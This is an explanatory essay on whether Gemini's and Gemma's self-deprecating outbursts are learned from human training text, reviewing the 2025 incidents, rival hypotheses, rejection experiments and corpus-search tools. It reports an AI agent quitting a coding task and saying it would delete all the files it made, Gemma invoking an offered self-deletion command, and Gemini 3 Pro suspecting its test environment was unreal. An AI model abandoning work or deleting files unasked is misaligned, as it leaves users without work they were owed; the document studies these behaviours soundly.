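# Testing whether AI agents' self-deprecating outbursts come from their training data

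## Self-deprecating outbursts by AI agents and the suspicion that they were copied from people

In a self-deprecating outburst, a language model that has failed at a task goes well beyond an ordinary apology and insults or despairs of itself. The best-known cases come from Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. In the summer of 2025, people using Gemini to write or fix software saw it call itself a fool, a failure and a disgrace. Gemma, a family of smaller models whose weights Google publishes, behaves similarly in tests. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports strong negative emotion in over 70% of eight-turn conversations with one Gemma model, compared with less than 1% for models from other developers.

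Most of the 2025 cases involved an agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can work through a task with nobody typing. A coding agent edits files, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Every error message and every remark the model makes is added to the text it uses to generate its next remark. A bug that is hard to fix can keep this cycle going for dozens of rounds.

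An obvious guess is that the outbursts occur because the training data contained people writing that way in similar situations. This is called the imitation account. Language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, including a lot of miserable text by people who had failed at the same thing for hours. The suspected text is the frustrated posts, comments and chat by developers and gamers that would be the source of the outbursts if the account is right.

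### The episodes of summer 2025

On 23 June 2025 Duncan Haldane, chief executive of JITX, posted a screenshot on X of a coding session that Gemini had given up on. Gemini's message began "I quit" and called the code and the test cursed and itself a fool. *Self-loathing AI*, a blog post by Cook, reproduces a fuller version, in which Gemini recommends that Haldane find a more competent assistant and says it will delete all the files it created. Haldane later switched to encouraging the model, which he called "wholesome prompting", and according to Futurism the results impressed him.

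The episode that made the behaviour famous came in July. A Reddit user with the handle Level-Impossible13, who was building a compiler, left Gemini running unattended in the code editor Cursor and came back to a long log. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* describes the log in order. After the first attempt, Gemini wrote a status report that described the code as cleaner and the outlook as cautiously optimistic. Two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool" for missing an error in a macro. After four more, it made a remark about a marathon, then wrote "this is the moment of truth", followed immediately by "I am defeated". Its remarks grew steadily darker over more than 20 further attempts, with references to a monument to hubris, a broken man, and a man about to have a stroke. In the final message, Gemini apologised, forecast a complete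 mental breakdown, and listed everything it was a disgrace to, from its profession and family to all possible and impossible universes, before repeating "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row.

Much of this reads like something a tired person might type. Business Insider's *Google says it's working on a fix for Gemini's self-loathing* (2025) quotes a line from the same session about taking a break and returning "with a fresh pair of eyes". A language model has no eyes or family and can't have a stroke, so phrases like these do look borrowed from human writers. The ending looks less like human writing, since hardly anyone types the same sentence 86 times. Language models, however, are known to get stuck repeating themselves. Once a phrase has appeared several times in the text the model is continuing, another copy becomes the most likely continuation.

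Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) describes another user who asked Gemini to merge some old files and got back "useless" and "idiot" along with the familiar "disgrace". In another session, Gemini listed synonyms for a stupid person (numbskull, dunderhead, half-wit and so on) and then things it did not deserve, including prayers and good karma. In *Funny Derailing of Gemini Pro for Lint Errors* (2025), a thread on Cursor's user forum, a user reported seeing the behaviour three times, always after asking Gemini to clear lint errors, the automatic warnings that flag sloppy or suspicious code. A follow-up post adds that Gemini had fixed the errors before it ranted. If that is right, an outburst can occur without a real failure, as long as the text reads as though one has happened.

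These are screenshots and anecdotes, and the Reddit user himself expected readers to doubt that his was authentic. Google's response largely removed that doubt. On 7 August Logan Kilpatrick, a group product manager at Google DeepMind, replied on X to a meme account that had shared the posts. He called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug we are working to fix" and added that Gemini was not having that bad a day. In a statement to the news site Ars Technica, reprinted in Windows Central's *Google’s Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding*, a spokesperson then said that the bug "affects less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic" and that Google had already shipped updates that addressed it.

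That percentage is an upper bound on the share of all Gemini traffic affected, and most of that traffic presumably does not involve programs that repeatedly fail. The rate within sessions that do could be many times higher. The term "looping bug" describes the 86 repetitions well, but it does not explain why "I am defeated" had appeared more than 20 attempts earlier, or where Gemini got the vocabulary.

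### Who first blamed the training data

The earliest suggestion in the press coverage that the model was imitating people comes from a comment under the Reddit post. *Google Gemini struggles to write code* (Brodkin, 2025), an Ars Technica article, quotes the commenter, who thought the loop had arisen "probably because people like me wrote comments about code that sound like this". The commenter described despairing over an error, needing to sleep on it and coming back with fresh eyes, and was sure that "things like that" had ended up in the training data. It is unclear whether anyone had suggested this earlier.

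The comment has some value as testimony because the commenter, a programmer, admits to having written the kind of text that the account requires. It is weaker as evidence of a match because he was replying to Gemini's log, which already contained the line about fresh eyes. The similarity in wording may only show that he had read the log.

Journalists took up the idea loosely. PC Gamer's writer suggested that a model trained on a whole internet of tormented programmers might become a capable coder prone to berating itself. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* repeats another theory, from the technology news site The Register, that Gemini had absorbed the manner of gloomy fictional robots such as C-3PO and Marvin the Paranoid Android. Both explanations were based on the same few screenshots. Cook's guess doesn't depend on any particular kind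 of source text. Since a language model works by predicting tokens, he found it easy to imagine that "once it starts digging a hole it won't stop".

None of this coverage mentions gamers as a source of the behaviour. No explicit claim that Gemini learned its outbursts from gamer text has turned up elsewhere either, although someone may well have made one. In one of Futurism's examples, a user was developing a video game with Gemini, but the game was the task and has no bearing on where the words came from.

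The best lead on whether these outbursts were copied from people is an emoticon reported in an appendix to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Staff searched outputs from the model's post-training, partly by hand and partly with automated raters, for signs that it knew it was being evaluated. They also found that Gemini 3 Pro expressed frustration in situations that seemed contradictory or impossible, reacting in what they call "overly emotional ways", sometimes along with the thought that its environment might not be real. One chain of thought, the working text a model generates before it answers, contained the sentence "My trust in reality is fading" and a table-flipping emoticon, (╯°□°)╯︵ ┻━┻.

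People type that emoticon in game chat, but also on Reddit, in office messaging and in notes attached to broken code, so it suggests informal online writing in general as the source and is very weak evidence for gamers in particular. Google DeepMind offers no view on its origin. The passage also shows emotional reactions to impossible tasks in a later model than the one in the summer's screenshots, and this time the developer's own staff observed them.

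These explanations are all conjectures by users and journalists, and the extension to gamer text has very little support. Nobody quoted in the coverage had searched a corpus, or retrained a model to see whether the behaviour changed.

### Where frustrated people write, and what each training stage does

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text corpus. These corpora now run to trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages, to which developers add source code, books, scientific papers, encyclopedias and discussion sites. Google does not publish Gemini's corpus, but open corpora give an idea of what it may contain. The Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, includes code from GitHub, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, comments from Hacker News and chat logs from the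 Ubuntu support channels.

Developers vent in several of these places, though not equally:

- Code comments travel inside the source file, so any corpus with code in it has them. They include warnings to the next reader and admissions that the author has no idea why a line works.
- Commit messages are short notes that a programmer attaches to each saved change, and a run of them late at night can read like a diary of failed fixes. A corpus that takes only the current files of a project leaves them out.
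- Issue trackers hold bug reports and the arguments below them. The anger there tends to be aimed at the software or at its maintainers.
- Question sites attract people who are stuck, but moderators on the stricter ones edit out the personal asides.
- Forums and chat logs have few such rules, and are probably where plain despair is most common.

Gamers write in forums, on Reddit, under videos and in live-stream chat. Much of their most heated writing appears inside games or on servers that require a login, which web crawlers don't reach, so a corpus may contain less of it than gamers' reputation would suggest. Much of it also insults teammates, opponents or the game, while the imitation account depends on examples of people insulting themselves.

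Such text could affect a model through the training objective. The loss for each token in the corpus is −log p(token | all the tokens before it), and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss. If programmers in the corpus often call themselves idiots after a tenth failed attempt at a fix, raising the probability of "idiot" at that point lowers the loss. The objective applies equally to text that reflects a programmer's knowledge and text that reflects his mood, though the developer wants the model to learn only the knowledge. Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue almost any document in the manner of whoever seems to be writing it.

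Post-training covers the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example conversations, so examples that express despair would directly train it to do the same. Preference training, often done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning need not involve any human writing, since it works on what the model already produces, but it can strengthen or weaken a habit the model learned earlier.

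Google DeepMind gives a few details about these stages for Gemini 3 Pro. The chains of thought used in its supervised fine-tuning came from other reasoning models, not human writers, so the model is unlikely to have copied the table-flipping emoticon from sample thoughts written by a person. The emoticon could have come from pretraining, or indirectly from a model that had itself learned from human text. Reinforcement learning penalized overlong thoughts, but with minor exceptions the other rewards did not depend on what the thoughts contained. The reward scheme therefore gave little direct reason for emotional thoughts to disappear, since a correct solution would be rewarded whatever the tone of the thoughts that led to it.

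### Resembling a text and being caused by it

A language model starts from random numbers, so everything it can write comes from training in some sense. The claim that the outbursts are imitation is only interesting if it means that the suspected text caused them, rather than the rest of the corpus or the post-training. The suspected text caused the outbursts if an otherwise identical model, trained without that text, would produce fewer of them.

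An outburst's resemblance to a human comment does not establish that the comment caused it. Suppose someone found a comment on GitHub that read "I am a disgrace to my profession". The phrase is common and probably also appears in novels, newspaper columns and resignation letters. A model trained without that comment, or any like it, might still learn the phrase from those sources and learn from another source to use it after a failure. The commenter on Reddit may be right that Gemini's corpus included his remarks, but they may still have contributed nothing measurable.

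Training data can also cause an outburst without resembling it. Perhaps nobody before Gemini had called himself a disgrace to all possible and impossible universes. The sentence could still come from the writing of frustrated programmers, if the model learned a pattern from them (fail, apologise, then apologise harder) rather than a set of phrases. The cause could also be text that contains no despair, such as fine-tuning conversations in which a polite assistant apologises a little more warmly each time the user corrects it. Each example would be harmless and sound nothing like the log from July, but a model that learned the habit might grovel after thirty failed builds in a row.

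## What the imitation account predicts

The claim that Gemini learned its self-deprecating outbursts from frustrated programmers is too vague to test. It could mean that Gemini repeated sentences from its training data, or only that it picked up a tone. A search of the data that found no matching sentences would be evidence against repetition, but not against a borrowed tone. Other explanations don't involve frustrated people at all, and some of them predict the same results as the imitation account.

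### Four versions of the account

In the narrowest version of the imitation account, the model recalls specific sentences from its training data. This is possible because language models do memorise passages, mostly ones that occur many times in the corpus. The evidence would be a long run of consecutive tokens that appears in both the output and the training corpus (a long n-gram match). A short, common phrase would not count, but if somebody found the July log's whole list of things Gemini was a disgrace to in an old forum post, it would be hard to deny that the model had recalled it.

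In a looser version of the account, the model learns that people write more harshly about themselves after failing many times in a row, and it continues that pattern in new sentences. The outbursts would then reflect the combined influence of thousands of posts, with little effect from any single one.

The model might instead be playing a character, the despairing expert, which would shape its behaviour as well as its tone. People in despair give up, break things and send others elsewhere for help, much as Gemini did in Haldane's session. A model could learn this character just as well from novels and memoirs as from GitHub, so the suspected text matters less under this explanation. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, point out that human writing includes people who are crushed by failure, people who are energised by it and people who barely notice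 it. A model could learn all of these attitudes, and something would still have to determine which one it adopts.

In the version called "supply and selection" here, pretraining supplies the despairing pattern along with many others, and post-training makes it likely. The frustrated text is then necessary for the outbursts but not sufficient. This is the most modest version and the hardest to refute, since it allows for models that were trained on the same text but don't have the outbursts.

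### Three explanations that need no frustrated people

Post-training could produce the outbursts by rewarding apology. If the people or models that compare answers tend to prefer the one that admits its mistake more fully, training pushes towards fuller admissions, with no obvious stopping point after the seventh rejection. Some of the wording fits this explanation. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Gemini 2.5 Flash offers "my deepest, most sincere apologies", and "unacceptable" and "inexcusable" are among the words that mark the Gemini models' most frustrated replies. These phrases sound more like a customer relations letter than a comment in broken code. Gemma's typical words, such as "struggling", "myself" and "breath", sound more like a person at a desk.

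The habit could also come from a teacher, another model whose outputs serve as training examples. If the teacher has the habit, the student can learn it without seeing text from frustrated humans at that stage, and sometimes even from outputs that show no sign of the habit. Gemma and Gemini come from the same developer and behave alike, which fits this explanation and a shared reward scheme equally well. This explanation also doesn't account for how the teacher got the habit.

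A repetition loop needs even less. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, fed it one sentence up to 100 times in a row and measured how probable each new copy was. Their measure is the average token probability

TP(n) = (1/L) Σ p(token l of copy n | everything before it),

where L is the number of tokens in the sentence and the sum runs over all of them. A single earlier copy raised the probability of over 90% of the tokens. The average then climbed almost without interruption to a ceiling, and it climbed faster for sentences that the model had found likely at the start. Human writers are not the source of this, or at least not directly: back-to-back repeats make up only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia corpus. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports a marked rise after ten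 repeats in every large language model tested.

Like Google's "looping bug", though, a loop explains only why an outburst continues, not how it starts.

### Where the predictions differ

The table shows what each explanation predicts for four kinds of test. A corpus search checks whether the output's wording appears in the training text. An influence ranking orders training documents by how much they contributed to the output being traced, called the query. Changing the fine-tuning data means retraining a finished model on different examples. Corpus ablation means training otherwise identical models with and without the suspected text. The last column marks the main cases where two explanations predict the same result.

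| Explanation | Corpus search | Influence ranking | Changed fine-tuning data | Corpus ablation | Same prediction as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of sentences | Long exact matches | The matching documents come first | Calm examples make outbursts rarer | Removing the matching documents removes those sentences, not other outbursts | Borrowed style, for fine-tuning |
| Borrowed style | Short, scattered matches | Many frustrated posts, each with a small effect | Calm examples make outbursts rarer | Outbursts become rarer | Supply and selection, for search and ablation |
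| Despairing character | Short matches at most | Fiction and memoirs as well as posts | Training a different personality makes outbursts rarer | Little change if the fiction stays in | Rewarded apology, for ablation |
| Supply and selection | Short, scattered matches | Frustrated posts and post-training examples | New post-training can end outbursts with the corpus unchanged | Outbursts become rarer under the same post-training | Rewarded apology, for fine-tuning |
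| Rewarded apology | Stock apologies, little despair | Preference pairs, polite service language | Dropping the preference for apology makes outbursts rarer | Little change | Teacher's habit, for ablation |
| Teacher's habit | Matches in the teacher's outputs | Examples the teacher wrote | A calmer teacher makes outbursts rarer | Little change if the teacher stays the same | Rewarded apology, for ablation |
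| Repetition loop | No human match for the repeated block | Repetitive text such as lists and lyrics | Training against repetition shortens outbursts | Little change in the repetitions | Rewarded apology, for ablation |

Fine-tuning is the least useful test for telling the explanations apart, because almost all of them predict that calmer training data will produce a calmer model. Ablation, which removes the suspected text from the training data, is much more useful. If outbursts became clearly rarer without that text, the result would count against the three rivals as complete explanations. If nothing changed, it would count against the borrowed-style and supply-and-selection explanations, but the despairing-character explanation could still hold because the model could have learned the character from fiction.

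### How often Gemma despairs, and after what

Most of the measurements so far come from *Gemma Needs Help*, by Anna Soligo, Vladimir Mikulik and William Saunders. They gave each model a task and then told it repeatedly that its answer was wrong. Some tasks were number puzzles without a solution, such as making 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 along the way. Others were easy questions, such as the capital of France, or requests that real users had typed into a chatbot. Conversations lasted three to eight turns. The researchers collected 4,000 responses from each of nine models, including 2,000 from three-turn puzzles and only 200 from eight-turn puzzles.

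The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative quote in each response and gave it a frustration score from 0 to 10. In its instructions, "i am confused" is an example of a 1 or 2, and "i am going insane" is an example of a 5 or 6. A score of 5 or more counts as high. GPT-5-mini rescored 260 of the responses, and 78% of its ratings were within one point of the original scores.

Averaged over the test conditions, 35% of responses from Gemma 3 27B, the larger of the two Gemma models tested, scored high. *Gemma Needs Help*, as summarized by its authors, compares this with rates below 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. The full paper gives the below-1% figure only for eight-turn conversations, so it is better compared with Gemma's rate in those conversations, which is much higher than 35%.

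The score measures emotional intensity, which is not quite the same as self-deprecation. One response that scored 0 contains the sentence "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". A response can therefore score 0 even when it contains the kind of abject apology that the reward explanation predicts.

In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral remarks such as "Continue" or "Okay". Gemma's mean score on the impossible puzzles stayed at about 1.7 however long the conversation lasted, whereas under rejection it rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight turns. Being stuck did not raise the score unless Gemma was also told that it was wrong. This is slightly awkward for the idea that Gemma is imitating programmers who despair while working alone. But programmers working alone still get error messages from the compiler, and a model that receives only "Okay"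 may have little sign that it has failed.

### A shared corpus and one unusual family

To find out which training stage was responsible, the researchers compared base models with their finished counterparts, called instruct models. Base models aren't built for chat, so each model continued a partly written reply. The openings came from 20 highly frustrated Gemma responses, half about puzzles and half about text questions. The researchers cut the puzzle responses either 20 tokens in, while the tone was still neutral, or where the first emotional words appeared. They cut the text responses only at the emotional words. Claude rephrased the openings so that Gemma would not have the advantage of continuing its own style. The base and instruct versions of Gemma, Qwen (from Alibaba) and OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI) then each wrote 50 continuations of every opening.

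The base models behaved much alike. None averaged above 1.5 on puzzles. On text questions, OLMo's base model produced the most high scores, at 14%, compared with 8% for Gemma's and 5% for Qwen's. Post-training then raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. When continuing from the neutral openings, Gemma's instruct model reached a high score in 6% of continuations and its base model in 2%, while the instruct versions of Qwen and OLMo stayed at 0%.

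These percentages are small, and the 6% is roughly 30 of 500 continuations from ten puzzle openings, so I would trust the direction of the difference more than its size. The direction is still evidence against the idea that Gemma under pressure simply reverts to imitating raw web text. If it did, the base model should produce despairing text at least as often as the instruct model.

What follows for the imitation account takes a little algebra. Let R(C, T) be the rate of outbursts in a model with pretraining corpus C and post-training T. The comparison shows that R(C, Gemma's post-training) is high and R(C, OLMo's post-training) is low, for corpora that are probably similar in how much human despair they contain. A corpus that all the families share cannot by itself explain why one of them differs. The imitation account, however, is about another difference,

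R(C, Gemma's post-training) − R(C without the suspected text, Gemma's post-training),

and nobody has measured the second term. If it is near zero, the suspected text is necessary, even though Qwen and OLMo learned from similar text and stay calm. If it is as high as the first term, the account is wrong. The three developers' corpora are not identical, of course, but the similar base models suggest that the differences matter little for this behaviour.

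Other work suggests that many models can produce self-loathing text, even if they seldom do so unprompted. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), researchers steered models, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activations while it writes. Steering along a direction associated with pain produced strings of self-insults like "I am a failure, a loser, a waste of space", even when the prompt was as bland as one about putting receipts in a drawer. This happened in both Llama and Gemma models, and in base models too, though base models sometimes directed the insults at "you". *Whether, Not Which* (2026) adds that the internal activations of Llama 8B distinguish emotions about equally well before and after instruction tuning, but a model that can recognise despair will not necessarily express it.

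The closest parallel to selection by post-training is in Berg and Kaiser's *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026). They used steering to attach a pleasant or unpleasant internal state to one of two meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and let the model choose between the zones. In OLMo 2 32B, the hidden state hardly affected the base model's choice. The effect was still small after supervised fine-tuning and emerged mainly during DPO, although Jhaveri and colleagues note that the direction was almost the same at every stage. Preference training had therefore given an existing direction a new influence on behaviour. The experiment tested choices rather than outbursts, and the effect was not robust in two of the seven models, including Gemma 3 27B.

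### Follow-up tests on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

Neil Shah, in a post on the forum LessWrong, extended the rejections to 20 turns. Gemma 3 27B's mean score on maths puzzles reached 8.0. When the system prompt offered the model a command for deleting itself if it became too frustrated, the model used it in 49% of puzzle conversations, and almost never in a control without rejections. Late in these conversations, it stopped writing like an upset person, called itself "this unit" and treated its deletion as a procedure. Neither developers nor gamers write about themselves like this, so the passages look more like a character, perhaps a machine from fiction, than like the suspected training text. However, the prompt had introduced the idea of deletion, which may have led the model to play such a character.

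Several experiments bear on whether Gemma's despairing replies lead to more despair in its later ones. *Gemma Needs Help* describes an experiment that replaced all of the model's earlier replies with a placeholder. By the fifth turn, about 14% of responses to puzzles scored high for frustration, compared with about 80% in the full conversations. But the placeholder hid the failed attempts as well as the despair, so the despair may not explain the whole drop. Shah separated the two by rewriting Gemma's earlier replies in a calm tone while keeping their factual content. High frustration returned within five to seven further rejections. Gemma's own words evidently make its frustration rise faster, but rejection can bring the frustration back even when the earlier replies are calm.

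Jhaveri and colleagues compared conversations containing rejections with control conversations that had the same tasks and number of turns. On ordinary requests, the mean frustration score was 4.58 after four rejections and 0.33 in the control. Frustration then fell to nearly zero on a final neutral turn, even though the despairing replies were still in the context. If the model had only been repeating its earlier replies, its frustration should have continued. They tested one model on only 12 scenarios per setting, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

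Their fine-tuning results show that making a model calmer provides little evidence about the source of the outbursts. They trained Gemma on 6,000 of its own correct solutions to school maths problems, narrated in a calm tone, plus 1,500 episodes of finding and fixing an error. This cut the rise in frustration under rejection by 1.78 points. Neutral narration with the same episodes cut it by 1.20 points, and the difference between the two reductions was not significant. As a control, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained Gemma on 1,868 ordinary instructions without any calm responses to rejection. According to Shah, that too lowered frustration somewhat.

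DPO worked far better in *Gemma Needs Help*, where training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers cut the share of high scores from 35% to 0.3%. But when the researchers began the retrained model's reply for it with extreme despair, 38% of its continuations still scored high, about the same share as for the base model. The training had made the pattern unlikely but hadn't removed it, as supply and selection would predict. Rewarded apology also predicts the drop, so the result isn't evidence for one account over the other.

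Gemma 4 is much calmer than Gemma 3. In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* (2026), Dhoot and Shah repeated the rejection tests and found that Gemma 4's frustration still rose with each turn, to slightly above the level of other models but far below Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 never deleted itself. When they rewrote its first six replies to sound frustrated, its next replies dropped the tone, whereas Gemma 3 stayed as frustrated as the rewritten replies. They don't know what changed. Human despair is unlikely to have vanished from the training data between the two versions, so a change in post-training seems the likelier cause, but Google could also have filtered the data or switched teacher models.

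### Why a query should use the first outburst sentence

Repetition creates a practical problem for anyone who wants to trace an outburst to its source. It is tempting to use all 86 copies of "I am a disgrace" in the July log as the query. The log-probability of such a block is a sum,

log p(block) = Σ log p(copy k | the session so far and copies 1 to k − 1),

with k running from 1 to 86. Only the first term is about why a model that has failed at a task calls itself a disgrace. The other 85 are mostly about copying. An influence method that works on the whole sum may rank song choruses, spam and long lists above anything a frustrated programmer wrote. A corpus search for the block would probably find nothing, which somebody could mistake for evidence against imitation.

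The copies aren't even evidence of a single mechanism. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compares loops that a model falls into by itself with loops induced by examples in the prompt. Both kinds reinforce themselves, but the model is confident from the start in its own loops and only gradually becomes confident in the induced ones, even when the output is identical.

The trouble also starts before the first exact repeat. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), a study of models that listen and talk at the same time, found that the word that later dominated a loop was already becoming more frequent before the loop began. In the July session, too, gloomy remarks had accumulated well before the first "I am a disgrace". A better query is the much earlier sentence in which Gemini called itself "an absolute fool", together with the error messages and failed attempts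 that led up to it, because the log contained little despair to copy at that point.

Choosing queries by their frustration scores would make the problem worse. The judge's example of a 9 or 10 is "i am going insane" repeated four times, and the same sentence appearing once gets a 5 or 6. The highest-scoring outbursts will therefore include many loops, so the earliest sentence to reach a 5 is a safer query than the most dramatic one.

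## Searching training corpora for matching text

The most direct test of the imitation account is to search the model's training data for the wording of an outburst. This was impractical until recently, because scanning trillions of tokens for each phrase takes too long and the search function on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open corpora, does not work on datasets this large. Exact search is now fast and free for several open corpora, so the harder part is interpreting a match.

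### How exact search works

The search relies on a suffix array, an alphabetical index of every position in a text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, illustrates it with the string "banana$", where the dollar sign marks the end and sorts before any letter. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end, so position 0 gives "banana$", position 1 gives "anana$" and position 5 gives "a$". In alphabetical order the suffixes are

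$, a$, ana$, anana$, banana$, na$, nana$,

and the array stores only their starting positions: 6, 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2.

Each occurrence of a phrase is the start of a suffix, and sorting puts all these suffixes next to each other. To count "an", the program only has to find the first and last entries that begin with "an", which here are the third and fourth. To find each one, it checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the entry, and repeats with the remaining half. This takes about 40 steps for a list of a trillion entries.

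In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) applied this to language model corpora, using tokens in place of letters. Their search engine, infini-gram, needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the array. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine and 10 terabytes of disk. The engine can then count a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. According to *API Endpoint*, the documentation for infini-gram's public search service, "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

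The matching is literal, so "I am an idiot", "i am an idiot" and "I'm an idiot" are three different queries, although a researcher can join them with OR.

### How OLMoTrace searches a whole response

With infini-gram, the user has to choose which phrase to search for. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), takes a whole response from an OLMo model and automatically finds the phrases that also appear in the model's training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes five steps in this process.

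OLMoTrace first finds all maximal matching spans. A span qualifies if it occurs in the training data and is not part of a longer span that also does. It can't begin or end in the middle of a word, or continue past the end of a sentence or line. For example, *Gemma Needs Help* quotes Gemma as writing "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem". If, hypothetically, the longest matches in the corpus were "I am clearly failing", "failing spectacularly at" and "at this problem", those three would be the maximal spans. "Clearly failing" would also occur in the corpus, but OLMoTrace would drop it because it is part of the first span.

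Checking every span in a 450-token response would take about 100,000 searches, or 20 minutes according to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), a blog post by infini-gram's developer. OLMoTrace instead runs one search from each starting position, using all the text from there to the end of the response. That text is almost never in the corpus, but the search still finds where it would belong in the sorted list. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest beginning with it, so comparing it with both gives the longest match from that position.

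The second step keeps the rarest spans. OLMoTrace scores each one by

P(span) = f(token 1) × f(token 2) × … × f(last token),

where f is the token's share of all tokens in the training data. Long spans and unusual words give low values. For a response of L tokens, the tool keeps the 0.05 × L spans with the lowest scores, which is 23 for a 450-token response. The third step retrieves up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more. The fourth merges overlapping spans and combines excerpts from the same document. The fifth ranks the documents by BM25, a standard keyword score, according to how well they match the user's prompt and the response together.

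The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds in a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the search covers the full training data of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Of those tokens, 34 billion are from mid-training (a stage of more selective data late in pretraining) and 1.6 billion are from post-training. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant, meaning that they were on the same topic as the conversation.

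These defaults suit someone checking a fact better than someone tracing an outburst. When a response is mostly about code or a number puzzle, the rarest spans tend to contain variable names and figures, so a despairing sentence made of common words may be dropped in the second step. The final ranking similarly favours documents about the code or puzzle. It would be better to submit only the outburst sentence, keep all of its spans and draw the sample of documents separately with infini-gram.

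### Applying the search to outbursts

OLMo is the obvious model to use because Ai2 releases the data for every training stage. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the November 2025 announcement of the current family, lists a 5.9-trillion-token pretraining mix, 100 billion tokens for mid-training, about 50 billion for a long-document stage, and separate sets for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. But OLMo hardly ever has outbursts, and in *Gemma Needs Help*, even its instruct model's most frustrated replies were almost entirely technical.

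The base model is a better source of outbursts. At its 14% rate of high scores on text questions, collecting 200 would take roughly 1,400 continuations. But the base model's continuations followed emotional openings, so they are less suitable as queries than spontaneous outbursts. A researcher also can't learn anything about post-training from a base model's outbursts. Studying post-training would require the few outbursts that the instruct model produces.

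The procedure would then be as follows.

1. Collect the outbursts and keep the first sentence in each that reaches a frustration score of 5. Leave out any opening that the researcher supplied.
2. Extract the maximal matching spans from each sentence, and record their length and their score P(span).
3. Search each training stage separately. Post-training makes up only about 0.03% of OLMo 2's training tokens, so a random sample from the combined data would almost always miss it.
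4. Read the document around each hit and label it in three ways: where it comes from (code, a question site, a gaming forum, a novel), whether the writer is talking about himself, and whether a failure comes before the matching words.

Post-training datasets are small but can matter a great deal. When Liu and colleagues traced OLMo's correct answer to a competition maths problem, one line of the calculation appeared word for word in the post-training data. Matches in DPO data need a label showing whether they come from the preferred or the rejected answer, because a despairing sentence in a rejected answer would count against post-training as the source. The published reinforcement learning data consist mainly of prompts, so a search can't find what the model wrote in its attempts during training.

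Labeling a match requires plenty of context, because a description of the failed build may come long before the matching text. OLMoTrace initially shows 80 tokens around a match, while infini-gram can return up to 10,000 tokens of a document. infini-gram can also find candidates quickly by searching for two phrases near each other, such as "segfault" and "I'm an idiot" within 100 tokens. If either phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the engine by default checks only a sample of the documents containing it. According to infini-gram's documentation, the count for a pair of common words can then be zero even though the pair exists.

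*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study a behaviour, the moral judgements of OLMo 2 32B in several languages. It found little verbatim overlap with the training data in any language. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how long each part was, since a decision of a few words can't contain many matching tokens however the model arrived at it. Outbursts present the same problem because they are often one sentence in a long technical reply.

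### Why Gemini's outbursts are harder to trace

Google keeps its training data private, so researchers can search for Gemini's and Gemma's outbursts only in open corpora that Google may not have used, such as OLMo's, RedPajama or the Pile. A match would show that people write this way, but not that Gemini learned from that text. Finding no match would be just as inconclusive, because Google may have text that the open corpora lack. Ai2, which develops OLMo, does not collect from sites that explicitly disallow it, so its data may lack some forums.

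A larger index would help somewhat. Most pretraining corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of about a petabyte of web text. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* estimates that storing a suffix array for all of it would cost $560,000 a month. The developer's group has used a compressed index to make 46 terabytes of text searchable, including the first three months of Common Crawl's 2025 data. If a phrase is in that index, Google could also have collected it, but nobody outside the company knows whether its filters would have kept it.

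Google Search is not a substitute for searching the training data. Liu and colleagues mention a Gemini app feature that highlights parts of a reply and shows similar search results, but they consider it less useful for research because the results change in real time and are not the same as Gemini's training data.

The date of the corpus also matters, because news sites and forums have quoted Gemini's outbursts at length since the summer of 2025. A search of later web pages for "I am a disgrace" may find articles about Gemini. OLMo 2's training data don't have this problem, because OLMoTrace was already searching them in April 2025.

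### Comparing outbursts with ordinary apologies

Finding text that matches OLMo's outbursts can't support the imitation account without the same search for neutral apologies. Suppose that nearly a third of the spans from the outbursts turned up in GitHub issues, programming questions and gaming forums. Developers and gamers write a large share of the informal text online, so phrases from a calm apology might turn up in the same places just as often.

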